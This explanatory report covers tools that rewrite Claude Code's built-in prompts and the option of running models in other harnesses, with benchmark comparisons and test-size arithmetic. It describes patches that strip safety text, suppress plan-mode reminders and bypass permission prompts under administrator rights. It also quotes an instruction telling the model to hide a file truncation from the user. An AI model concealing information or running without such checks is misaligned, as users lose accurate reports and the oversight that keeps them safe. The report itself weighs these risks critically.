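Pinning keeps Claude Code's instructions fixed and a recording shows their wording, but users who dislike an instruction have to override it or patch the client. Several developers published tools for this in spring 2026, during the wave of complaints about Claude Code. The tools change the instructions the model receives, but the developers give little evidence that the agent then completes more tasks.

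### Three reasons to change a prompt

Some users rewrite the prompts because they want more thorough work. In *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, roman01la (2026) blames the built-in prompts for making the model cut corners. On 2 April, roman01la published a script that rewrites 11 passages in those prompts.

Other users rewrite the prompts to use fewer tokens. ykdojo maintains about 60 patches that shorten the system prompt (*Upgrading to a New Claude Code Version*). One patch deletes the reminder to cite code by file path and line number, which saves about 360 characters, or roughly 90 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price for cached input, that saves about two cents per thousand requests. A shorter prompt also leaves more room for the conversation.

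A third group wants to remove conflicting instructions. Suppose a team tells the model to write commit messages in the form "PROJ-142: fix login redirect", with nothing after the message. Claude Code's built-in instructions require a Co-Authored-By line at the end of each commit message, which conflicts with the team's rule. Anthropic uses this example in its documentation. The team can fix the conflict without a patch by setting the two `attribution` texts to empty strings and `includeGitInstructions` to false, which removes the built-in commit rules from the Bash tool's description.

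skrabe, in *lobotomized-claude-code*, goes much further. This set of replacement prompts for Opus 4.8 shortens the text that every request includes by about 30% and removes 39 prompts entirely. skrabe says that they covered unused features, duplicates and "safety theater", and that contradictory rules make the model drift.

roman01la and skrabe disagree about what is wrong with the prompts. roman01la adds instructions to be thorough, while skrabe deletes them because Opus 4.8 either works thoroughly by default or gets worse when nagged. Both could be right, since roman01la wrote the script before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 or 4.8. skrabe keeps a separate set of prompts for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A patch that helps with one model may therefore be useless or harmful with the next.

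Some edits concern honesty more than quality. According to the documentation for *ccmod*, another patching tool, Claude Code gave the model only the first part of a very long file, with a note that included "Don't tell the user about this truncation." *ccmod* replaces the note with one stating how many lines the model has read.

### What roman01la's script changes

The script installs the npm copy of Claude Code, which was still readable JavaScript at the time, backs it up, and searches the installed copy for the exact wording of each passage. It replaces the passages it finds and checks that the program can still print its version number. Finally, it makes the `claude` command start the patched copy.

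In one passage, the vendor told the model not to add features, reorganise code or make improvements beyond the request, and added that a bug fix doesn't need the surrounding code cleaned up. roman01la's replacement still rules out unrelated features, but instructs the model to fix nearby code if it is broken, fragile or part of the problem.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a function that rejects 29 February, and the function below it has the same mistake. The agent should fix only the first function under the original text, but both under the new text. Some users would welcome the second fix, but others would have to review a change they had not asked for.

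Another edit keeps the instruction to write briefly but adds that it does not apply to code changes or to how deeply the agent investigates. Anthropic has since made a similar distinction in its built-in Concise style, which shortens Claude's replies but, according to Anthropic's *Output styles*, leaves the engineering work as thorough as before.

### Does counting instructions show their influence?

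roman01la counted 15 to 20 instructions to be minimal and only 3 or 4 to be thorough, and calls this a 5:1 ratio in favour of laziness. The ranges allow anything from just under 4:1 to almost 7:1. roman01la does not list all the instructions, so other people cannot check the count.

The result also depends on how one classifies each sentence. One instruction belongs on both sides because it told subagents to complete the task fully, neither gold-plating it nor leaving it half-done. Another told the model not to use three sentences where one would do, but it already exempted code and tool calls, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was telling the model to write less code.

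Three of the 11 edits change instructions for subagents, such as the one that explores a project's files. A main agent that does the work itself never receives those instructions.

Even a correct count of instructions would not measure their influence. One specific rule, such as a word limit, can change the output more than ten vague requests for simplicity. *ccmod*'s documentation lists six brevity instructions and argues that their effects compound. This is plausible, but the documentation gives no measurements. An ablation would be better evidence. In April, Anthropic used one to trace a lower score to a single line of the prompt.

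### How tweakcc edits the client

roman01la's script contains a fixed set of edits. With Piebald's *tweakcc*, users can write their own:

1. tweakcc identifies the installed version of Claude Code and downloads Piebald's list of prompt fragments for it.
2. It creates a text file for each fragment, containing Anthropic's wording.
3. The user edits any of these files and runs `npx tweakcc --apply`.
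4. tweakcc restores a clean backup of the client, so that it never applies new edits on top of old ones.
5. It writes the edited fragments into the client's JavaScript. If the client is a native program, tweakcc first extracts the JavaScript and afterwards packs it back in.

An update to Claude Code replaces the patched program, so the user has to run the command again. tweakcc keeps the edits in separate files and updates the fragments that the user has not changed. If the user and Anthropic have changed the same fragment, tweakcc keeps the user's version and creates a web page that shows the two sets of changes side by side. The user has to combine them by hand.

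Suppose a user has shortened a fragment about git, and Anthropic later adds a rule to it against deleting branches. If the user ignores the conflict, the agent may never receive the new rule.

A tool can only edit fragments it knows about. In *tweakcc-fixed*, a separate version of tweakcc, skrabe counted 383 prompts in Claude Code 2.1.167, compared with 340 in Piebald's list for the previous version. The tool also covers about 30 kinds of system reminder, and users can suppress a reminder by leaving its file empty.

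The gaps in the built-in text contain shortened variable names that change from one release to the next, so *ccmod* searches for several stable pieces of English in the right order and copies whatever lies between them into the replacement. ykdojo's patches handle the gaps in a similar way.

### Can users patch the native program?

roman01la writes that the native program "can't be patched" because of integrity checks on its bytecode, a precompiled form of the JavaScript. But Piebald supports patching native installations on Windows, macOS and Linux. According to NewReleases' *npm tweakcc 3.0.0*, Piebald's tool has done so since that release, which came out when Claude Code was at about version 2.0.36, long before roman01la's script.

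The two accounts probably refer to different methods. A user who overwrites a sentence inside the program file leaves the old bytecode in place, so the edit may have no effect or the program may fail. A patching tool can instead extract the JavaScript, edit it and rebuild the program around it. skrabe's version also clears the old bytecode. On a Mac, the tools have to sign the program again because any change invalidates its signature. *ccmod* and ykdojo also patch native programs, so roman01la's statement is not true in general.

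It is still unclear whether tweakcc applies prompt edits to native installations. Piebald guarantees that the edits work with any Claude Code version for which it has a list of fragments. In June 2026 skrabe wrote that tweakcc turns prompt edits off for native installations and that only skrabe's version applies them. skrabe maintains the rival tool, so this claim isn't enough on its own, but users can easily check it. Anthropic's `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` setting makes Claude Code save each request to a folder, where the user can search for the edited sentence.

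### Why updates break patches

Comments under roman01la's script show how quickly a fixed set of edits goes out of date:

| Claude Code version | What happened to the 11 edits |
|---|---|
| 2.1.100 | The script could not find three passages, because Anthropic had deleted them |
| 2.1.111 | It could not find five, because Anthropic had also reworded two |
| 2.1.113 | The npm package no longer contained the JavaScript file |

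One of the reworded passages told the model that three similar lines of code are better than a premature abstraction. By version 2.1.111, Anthropic had dropped the words "of code". The instruction was still there, but the script skipped it because it searched for the exact old sentence.

A user could also misread the change in 2.1.100. One commenter concluded that Anthropic had fixed the problem, since the three strongest demands for brevity were gone. But another commenter's comparison shows that Anthropic had added a section on communication in 2.1.98. By 2.1.112, that section limited the end-of-turn summary to one or two sentences. The script had no edit for that section.

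The script gives a general warning only if it skips more than three edits, so it gave none for 2.1.100. It can also reapply the edits automatically after each update, but it then writes the list of skipped edits to a log file, and a user who doesn't read the log could believe that all 11 edits still work.

*ccmod* is more cautious. It reports which text it could not find, and after three failed attempts it stops patching until the user intervenes.

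After Anthropic switched to the native program, one commenter went back to 2.1.112. That kept the patch working, but it also kept the `sudo` flaw that Anthropic fixed in 2.1.113. Another commenter wrote a proxy that replaces text in each request on its way to Anthropic. This avoids editing the client, but it still fails when the wording changes.

Mistakes in the patches can also break the client. ykdojo warns that deleting an entire section can cause an error, because Anthropic's API rejects empty blocks of text. Leaving a meaningless heading in its place avoids this. A replacement that uses an outdated function name can stop the program from starting. ykdojo has a separate copy of Claude Code repair the patches in a container, an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage the main installation.

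### What users can change without a patch

Claude Code has four official ways to add or replace instructions:

| Method | Which text it reaches | Does it survive updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Project file (CLAUDE.md) | Adds text to the conversation; removes nothing | Yes |
| Output style | Adds instructions for the main conversation; a custom style can also leave out the built-in software engineering section | Yes |
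| Appended prompt (`--append-system-prompt`) | Adds text to the end of the main system prompt; removes nothing | Yes, if the user keeps starting Claude Code with the option |
| Replaced prompt (`--system-prompt`) | Replaces the main system prompt; most reminders and the tool descriptions remain | Yes, but the user no longer receives Anthropic's changes to it |
| Patched client | Any built-in text the tool can find, including tool descriptions, subagent prompts and, with some tools, reminders | No; the user or the tool has to reapply it, and some edits may no longer match |

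One of roman01la's readers asked for a way to add a single sentence to the prompt without replacing any existing text. The sentence would tell the model to choose the approach that correctly and completely solves the problem. A user can do this by putting the sentence in a file and loading it with `--append-system-prompt-file`, an option listed in Anthropic's *CLI reference*.

The main objection to adding text is that the old instruction remains. According to *ccmod*'s documentation, instructions in CLAUDE.md have to compete with the system prompt, whereas a patch removes the opposing instruction. This is an advantage of patching, but it may be small. Anthropic says instructions in a user message carry only "marginally less weight" than the same text in the system prompt, although it gives no figures.

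By default, a custom output style leaves out the section of Claude Code's system prompt on how to scope changes, write comments and verify work, which includes much of what roman01la wanted to change. A user who only wants a different tone can keep this section by setting `keep-coding-instructions` to true. The shorter system prompt for the newest models does not contain the section, so the setting has no effect there unless the user also sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SIMPLE_SYSTEM_PROMPT` to 0, which selects the full prompt.

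Subagents are harder to customize because most have their own system prompts, which an output style does not affect. One option appends text to every subagent's prompt, but only in non-interactive mode, for example in an automated build. A user who wants different wording in the built-in subagents' prompts during interactive sessions therefore has a better reason to patch than someone who dislikes a line in the main prompt.

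Replacing the whole prompt gives users the most control of any official method, but they have to maintain the new prompt. Anthropic recommends this for agents that differ greatly from Claude Code, such as a support bot. The built-in prompt explains what a system reminder is. If users leave that explanation out of their replacement, the model can't learn from the prompt that reminders come from the program and not from the user.

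### What the evidence shows

Most of the evidence that patches work is testimonials. One user updated the script on 16 April and reported that "Opus is thinking properly again". But Anthropic had fixed the loss of earlier reasoning on 10 April, and it released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A user who patched and updated at about the same time could easily credit the patch with an improvement that came from Anthropic.

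People who see no difference are also less likely to comment. One developer extended the edits to every prompt that tweakcc could extract, but wrote that he had not yet tested them thoroughly.

roman01la did compare the agent with and without the patch. Both versions got the same task, to port box2d, a physics engine with about 30,000 lines of C, to JavaScript.

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
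|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,419 | 1,885 |
| Files | 7 | 2 |
| Finding objects that might collide | Compares every pair | Uses a tree, as box2d does |
| Steps per frame | One | Four smaller ones, for stability |

The patched agent's program is closer to the original. Comparing every pair of objects is a real shortcut, since a scene with 1,000 objects has 499,500 pairs. This is the result we would expect if the patch had worked.

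But roman01la reports only one program from each version, and a model can give different answers to the same request. A second attempt without the patch might also have used the tree. roman01la reports no measurements of speed or accuracy, and a program with a third more code is not necessarily better. roman01la also describes the unpatched agent's program as more cleanly organised.

roman01la credits three of the edits with most of the improvement, but the comparison applied all 11 at once and cannot separate them. One of the three changes only the instructions for subagents. It could have had an effect only if the agent used subagents, which roman01la does not report.

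The choice of task matters too. Porting a large engine requires completeness, but on a one-line bug fix the same instructions could lead the agent to make unwanted changes. A fair test would include both kinds of task.

The other projects offer less evidence. skrabe measures how much text the new prompts save, but not how many tasks the agent solves. *ccmod*'s documentation gives no success rates, and ykdojo's checklist confirms only that a patched client runs, not that it works as well as before. None of them describes a controlled test, in which the same agent attempts many tasks with and without the patch and nothing else changes.

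A single line of the prompt mattered in Anthropic's April ablation, but most of the prompt did not matter when Anthropic cut it in July. Many edits therefore probably have little effect on success, though a few matter.

### How large would a fair test have to be?

Small effects need very large tests. Suppose the agent solves 50% of tasks with one prompt and 47% with another. The usual formula for the number of tasks per prompt is:

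n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of finding a difference if the prompts are equally good. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With success rates of 0.50 and 0.47, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4991 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,350 tasks for each prompt. Testing both prompts would therefore take about 8,700 runs, compared with the two that roman01la did.

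A larger difference is much easier to detect. If the second prompt lowered success to 40%, about 385 tasks per prompt would be enough.

The calculation assumes that each prompt gets different tasks. If both prompts get the same tasks, the test can be smaller, because it no longer matters that some tasks are harder than others. Only tasks that one prompt solves and the other fails help show which prompt is better.

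For example, suppose the results differ on 10% of tasks. The first prompt alone succeeds on 6.5% and the second alone on 3.5%, which again makes a difference of three percentage points. The number of tasks needed depends on how often the results differ:

| Tasks on which the two prompts give different results | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 870 | About 1,740 |
| 20% | About 1,740 | About 3,480 |
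| 50% | About 4,360 | About 8,720 |

In the last row, pairing saves nothing. This would happen if every task were a coin toss, because the result with one prompt would not help predict the result with the other. Real agents are somewhere in between. They always solve some tasks and never solve others, but on many the result varies even with the same prompt. A tester should run the same prompt twice on a sample of tasks to see how often the results differ by chance, and then use that rate to choose the size of the test.

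Testing each of the 11 edits separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one appeared to make a difference at the 5% level. The tester needs a stricter threshold or a second test of any edit that seems to work.

The two groups of runs must also differ only in the prompt. They need the same client version, model and effort level, with feature flags off, and the tester should alternate between the prompts so that a fault on Anthropic's servers affects both equally. Each run should start a new session. Since version 2.1.265, Claude Code by default reuses the prompt from a session's first request until it summarises the conversation. Someone who edits an appended prompt and resumes an old session may therefore be testing the old text.

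Few individuals can afford thousands of runs, but they can test for large effects or measure something other than success. If the aim is to save tokens, a few dozen paired tasks may be enough to show the saving, though not to rule out a small loss of quality. To measure thoroughness, reviewers could compare pairs of results without knowing which came from the patched agent.

Users could test on their own tasks, without a patch, Anthropic's finding that the short prompt causes no measurable loss. On a model that gets the short prompt by default, they could run the same tasks with the default setting and with `CLAUDE_CODE_SIMPLE_SYSTEM_PROMPT` set to 0, which restores the full prompt.

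### The risks of patching

Users who replace the built-in prompt can lose safety instructions without meaning to. Anthropic's prompt includes security and safety instructions, but a replacement contains only what the user writes. Anthropic noted in a 2025 version of its documentation that these users have to add the built-in safety text themselves.

Patches can remove such text piece by piece. skrabe keeps the instruction to ask before destructive actions and strengthens the warnings about untrusted web pages, but users still have to trust skrabe's judgement about which rules are only for show. skrabe's tool can also suppress the reminders for plan mode. Plan mode relied mainly on such text when Ronacher examined it, so replacing those reminders with an empty file could remove most of the protection.

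Some options in tweakcc change the client's code as well as its prompts. One automatically approves the agent's plans. Another lets Claude Code skip its permission prompts while it runs with administrator rights, a combination that Anthropic blocks. These options are off by default, and Piebald warns users about the second one.

Patching also means running a stranger's code in a program that can read and change the user's files. roman01la's script is short enough to read in full, but tweakcc can load a patch from any web address, and *cc patch* installs patch collections from other people's repositories. tweakcc runs a downloaded script without access to files or the network, but Piebald points out that the script could still write malicious code into Claude Code, which would run the next time the user starts it. Users should therefore read the changes tweakcc lists before approving them.

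A patched client no longer matches Anthropic's published checksum. A team that uses checksums to detect tampering would need to calculate its own from a patched copy it has reviewed, and repeat this after every update.

Users who modify the prompts also have a harder time getting help. skrabe states that Anthropic does not endorse the modified prompts and that people use them at their own risk. Anthropic's support staff cannot reproduce a fault that depends on a user's private edits. Before reporting a bug, users should check whether it also occurs in the original client.

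It is less clear whether users may legally modify Claude Code. *ccmod*'s documentation says the tool only changes a local copy and does not touch billing or authentication, but it does not claim that Anthropic permits this. It tells users to read the terms of service and decide for themselves. The open-source licences of tweakcc and *ccmod* cover only the tools, not Claude Code. Software contracts often restrict modification and reverse engineering, so a company should check its agreement with Anthropic before distributing a patched client to staff. Codex's open-source licence allows users to change the program.

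Most people who dislike an instruction should first try an appended prompt or an output style, and compare the results on their own tasks. A patch is worth considering if the unwanted text is somewhere the official options cannot reach and someone is willing to check the edits after each update.

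## What changes when users replace the harness?

Instead of patching Claude Code, a user can run the same model in a different harness and choose all the instructions and tools that the client sends. Mario Zechner, who wrote claude-trace and cchistory, built the coding agent pi to have that control.

In tests on the same model, a good replacement harness usually solves about as many tasks as the vendor's. But the user takes on more of the upkeep, and the vendor still controls the model, its price and the rules for using it.

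### How pi works

Zechner explains in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (30 November 2025) that he had liked Claude Code when it was simple, but by the time of writing he had no use for 80% of its features. Anthropic changed the system prompt and tools with every release, which broke his workflows. He also wanted to control exactly what the model received, but harnesses inserted text without showing it in the interface.

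pi's original system prompt fits on one screen. It tells the model that it is an expert coding assistant, lists the tools, gives seven short guidelines and points to pi's documentation. The four tools read files, write files, replace exact text in files and run shell commands. The prompt and tool definitions together come to less than 1,000 tokens. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured about 16,600 tokens for the same parts of Claude Code and 7,000 for OpenCode, an open-source agent.

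At its release, pi added only the user's AGENTS.md files to its system prompt, and users could replace that prompt completely. Zechner argues that frontier models have had so much training on coding that they already know what a coding agent is.

He left out several features that other agents have:

| Missing feature | Zechner's reason | What pi's users could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | The user can't see what they do | Start a second copy of pi from the shell |
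| Plan mode | The user can't see which files the agent read for the plan | Have the agent write the plan to a file |
| MCP | One browser-control server adds 13,700 tokens to every session | Give the agent a small program with a README |
| Permission prompts | An agent that can write and run code can get around them | Run pi in a container |

For someone who switches from Claude Code to pi, the most serious omission is permission prompts. pi can run any command with the user's own access rights without asking first. A rule that stops an agent from reading a password file protects against ordinary mistakes, although Zechner calls other agents' safeguards mostly "security theater". pi's users have to arrange their own protection.

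Zechner tested pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He ran every task five times and compared pi with the leaderboard of 2 December 2025. *Building pi in a World of Slop* (Zechner, 2026) ranks pi sixth, although the talk's summary dates the leaderboard to October. pi could not yet summarise long conversations at the time. The result shows that a very small harness can compete, but not how much the harness contributed, because Zechner compared pi with agents that used their own vendors' models.

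pi has grown since then. Zechner joined the company Earendil in April 2026 and took pi with him, as he announced in *I've sold out* (2026). On 27 November, Earendil released version 1.7.0, according to Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026). In 2025, Zechner wrote that pi "does not and will not support MCP", but Amplifying's *Pi* now lists MCP as a built-in feature and counts more than 111,000 stars for pi on GitHub.

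### The same 80 tasks in vendor and neutral harnesses

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether a vendor's own harness solves more tasks than a neutral one when both run the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex SDK. Both models also ran in deepagents, a harness that works with models from several companies.

The tasks came from a private collection of 256 that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Of these, 179 came from one company's code and 77 were recent programming-contest problems. Both vendor combinations first attempted all 256. Arjmandi then chose the 24 tasks that only one had solved, 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Each harness attempted these 80 tasks twice, with 20 minutes per attempt, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked.

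| Model and tasks | Vendor's harness | deepagents | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
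| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | Not available |

Neither model did clearly better in its vendor's harness, but the test was too small to prove the harnesses equal. For Opus 4.8, the interval runs from a 10-point advantage for deepagents to a 7.5-point advantage for Anthropic's harness, and a difference of either size would matter to a team.

The overall result for Opus also combines two opposite differences that nearly cancel out. Anthropic's harness did worse on repository tasks and better on contest tasks. If task type were unrelated to the result, a contrast this large would appear in only about 3 of every 1,000 random relabellings of the tasks.

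However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and cannot say how many others were considered, so the pattern could be a coincidence. The contest result also depends on very little data, since 23.7 points is nine of 38 attempts. Until a new test with the split fixed in advance confirms the pattern, it is a reason for teams to test harnesses on their own kind of work, but not to choose deepagents for repositories.

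The harnesses differed more clearly in speed than in success. Completed Opus runs took a median of 392 seconds in Anthropic's harness and 596 seconds in deepagents. deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's harness. In 11 of those 32 runs, the code passed the tests when time ran out. With a longer limit, deepagents might have solved more tasks, but a programmer would have had to wait longer.

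At list prices, each solved task on Opus 4.8 cost about $3.10 in Anthropic's harness and $5.07 in deepagents, or 1.6 times as much. The ratio falls to 1.3 if the cost for Anthropic's harness is the one reported by Anthropic's own software. On GPT-5.5, the costs were $2.88 and $3.39, a ratio of 1.2.

The cost ratio for Opus is very uncertain, because 58 runs ended without a usage record and Anthropic charged about $288 more than the recorded usage accounts for. If Anthropic's harness caused all of that extra cost, deepagents cost 0.7 times as much as Anthropic's harness. If deepagents caused it all, it cost 2.3 times as much. On the OpenAI account, the estimated and actual charges agreed within 4%.

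Arjmandi had already withdrawn higher ratios from an August version of the study. deepagents includes cached tokens in its input count, and the cost program added them a second time. A run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to the cache, therefore seemed to use 1,950. Anyone comparing the costs of two harnesses should first check how each one counts cached tokens.

### How much difference can a harness make?

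Dash (2026), in *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, reports a much larger effect. Kimi K3's success rate on 25 tasks ranged from 68% to 88% across eight harnesses. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, cites this range and calls it "about the only thing anyone has properly measured".

The test is weak evidence about coding agents because its tasks involved business applications such as Gmail, Google Sheets and Slack, and each harness has only one scored result per task. The range of 20 percentage points is a difference of five tasks. Oh My Pi did best with 22 tasks solved, while Claude Code solved 19, pi 18 and Codex 17.

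Chance could explain most of the range. All eight harnesses solved 12 of the tasks and all failed another three, so their results differed on only 10. If the harnesses were equally good and luck decided those 10, the best and worst would typically differ by about four tasks, or 16 points. Under that assumption, Cochran's Q, a standard test for such data, gives a 17% chance of differences at least as large as those Dash found.

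The ranking also changed with the model. Composio's *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash* tested eight harnesses on 30 tasks. pi, which had tied for fifth in the company's test with Kimi K3, came first with 20 of 30, according to *Pi agent is just better*. Claude Code and Codex tied at 16.

Liu and Han provide better evidence because they ran the same harness repeatedly to see how much results vary when the harness doesn't change. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a small harness with only a shell tool. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

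On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently best, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 were very close:

| Harness | 45 hardest tasks solved | Success on 391 other tasks | Cost per attempt on the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 36, 37 and 36 in three runs | 95.1% | $0.42 |
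| mini-SWE-agent | 37 | 93.1% | $0.39 |
| OpenCode | 38 | 93.4% | $0.39 |

Claude Code's lead of about two points on the larger set is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 90% intervals for the lead range from zero to four points. Even if the lead is real, it is much smaller than the 20 points in Dash's test.

Results did differ between harnesses for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the larger set of tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses. One likely reason is that OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when an answer reached the maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

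A harness also matters more when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, a configuration that shortened old tool results raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 of 169 when the window was 20,480 tokens. With a wide window, it made almost no difference, according to Arjmandi's summary of the study.

Replacing the harness can change costs far more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev found differences of at most eight points in success but a 40-fold difference in token costs. Liu and Han found that, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest prompt, because it took 141 steps on average, compared with Claude Code's 104.

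*How good is your harness?* finds a larger effect on success. It estimates that choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 improves the score about as much as choosing the best model. This can be true even if the leading harnesses are similar, provided some others are poor. For a user who already has a good harness, the evidence from repeated runs suggests that switching will probably change the success rate by only a few points, with occasional exceptions.

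### Does the model work best in its vendor's harness?

A vendor can train a model to use the tools in its harness and then adjust the prompts to suit the model. That training may be less useful in other harnesses. *Harnesses Aren't Portable* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code's to-do list tool, which only writes the plan into the conversation. Claude models learned to use the list to track long tasks, but the author expects it to be useless to other models. Zechner also thinks that models have probably had some training on their vendors' harnesses.

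Narrow training can make a model depend on a harness. Thangarajah and colleagues, whose study Liu and Han cite, found that models trained on sessions from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another. The original models varied far less between harnesses.

Claude Code has also outperformed a generic agent on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks about reproducing scientific results from code. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 37.8% in the generic agent, a difference of 11 tasks. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 35.6 points, or 16 tasks.

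But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage for the same Opus 4.5. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, almost exactly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other harness in only 14.5% of samples.

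METR ran its tests without a user, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI designed their harnesses mainly for people who check in during the work. METR also used the general GPT-5 model instead of the version specialised for Codex. These differences may have hidden some benefit of joint tuning. They don't explain why Opus 4.5 gained so much on CORE-Bench, so the advantage probably depends on the tasks and on the quality of the generic agent.

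In one comparison, both vendors' models did better in an outside harness. *Aftermarket Harnesses* (Tunguz, 2026) reports tests by the security company Endor Labs in which GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 61.5% of tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, while Opus 4.7 did so for 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. The large difference for GPT-5.5 could come from one bad setting, like the length limit in OpenCode, so it doesn't show that Cursor is generally better.

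The newer results give little evidence that users need the vendor's harness to solve more tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well in deepagents, and any lead for Claude Code with Opus 5.5 was small. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's own harness solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks, while the three general harnesses solved 19 to 23. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, advertises that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code. Liu and Han could not have reliably detected a gain that small for a single model, even with 445 tasks.

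Tuning a model and harness together may still make an agent faster or cheaper. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness needed about half as many tool calls as deepagents. But the cost of running Opus 5.5 differed by only 8% between Claude Code and the cheapest alternative, so the saving depends on which replacement harness is used.

### What the vendor still controls

Users of pi don't receive Claude Code's prompt changes or feature flags, or the base instructions that OpenAI can send to Codex. A replacement harness would also have avoided Claude Code's three problems in March and April 2026, which did not affect the API.

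Replacing the harness would not have avoided the serving faults of 2025, because every harness sends its requests to the same kind of servers. In Zechner's pi benchmark, errors increased and results got worse once the US West Coast started its working day, so he began a second run that paused during those hours.

Vendors also decide which models remain available. In November 2026, pi's developers changed its default Mistral model because Mistral had retired the old one, according to Releasebot. They also added a notice for cases in which OpenAI's server drops earlier reasoning from a request, which pi can't prevent.

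Users can reduce this dependence by choosing a harness that supports several vendors. One such harness, pi, can pass a conversation from a Claude model to a GPT model, although the GPT model receives the earlier reasoning only as ordinary text. If a model's price rises or it becomes unavailable, users can switch models and keep their tools and instructions, but the new model may respond to them differently.

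### Can Claude subscribers use another harness?

A subscription includes a certain amount of use for a fixed monthly price, while API customers pay for every token. Agents can use far more computing power than a person typing questions, which makes flat prices hard for vendors to sustain, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) explains. Anthropic changed its rules for third-party harnesses repeatedly in 2026:

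| Date | Anthropic's rule or announcement |
|---|---|
| February | The terms prohibit signing in to other products and tools with a Free, Pro or Max plan |
| 4 April | Subscription limits no longer cover third-party harnesses, so users have to pay for extra usage |
| 13 May | From 15 June, subscribers will get a separate monthly credit for third-party harnesses and the Agent SDK |
| 15 June | Anthropic pauses the May plan, and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits" |
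| 7 October | Max, Ultra and Team plans include monthly API credits |

TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reports the February change. *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions* reproduces the April notice, which began with OpenClaw, a popular agent built on pi. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team as explaining that "subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." The credit announced in May would have been $20 a month for Pro and up to $200 for Max.

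The last two changes are in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). The June wording is hard to reconcile with the April notice, because third-party apps could not "still" use the limits if Anthropic had excluded them. The page does not give the date when Anthropic allowed this use again. The October update confirms that the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, Claude Code's non-interactive mode, draw on the subscription when the user signs in with a plan. It does not mention third-party apps.

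Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* is stricter and reserves plan sign-in for ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications. Third-party developers should use API keys. They may not offer Claude.ai login in their own products or send requests with a user's plan credentials. Anthropic may enforce these rules without notice.

A third-party harness may therefore accept a Claude subscription today without Anthropic's clear permission to offer that login. pi supported Claude Pro and Max sign-in when Zechner released it. An API key is safer for a team that needs its agent to keep working, because Anthropic explicitly allows it. The October credits cover the Claude API, so they should also pay for some use in pi with a key from the linked account. Pro subscribers don't get these credits.

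The API can cost heavy users much more than a subscription. $200 would pay for about 40 solved tasks in deepagents with Opus 4.8, at Arjmandi's estimate of $5.07 each, or about 500 attempts in OpenCode with Opus 5.5, at Liu and Han's figure of $0.39 each. Since the cost depends so much on the work, users should measure the API cost of a typical week before they give up a subscription.

OpenAI has been more permissive. In February, it allowed people to use its subscriptions in third-party agents, according to TBPN Digest. OpenAI could change that policy too.

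### A replacement also needs upkeep and pinning

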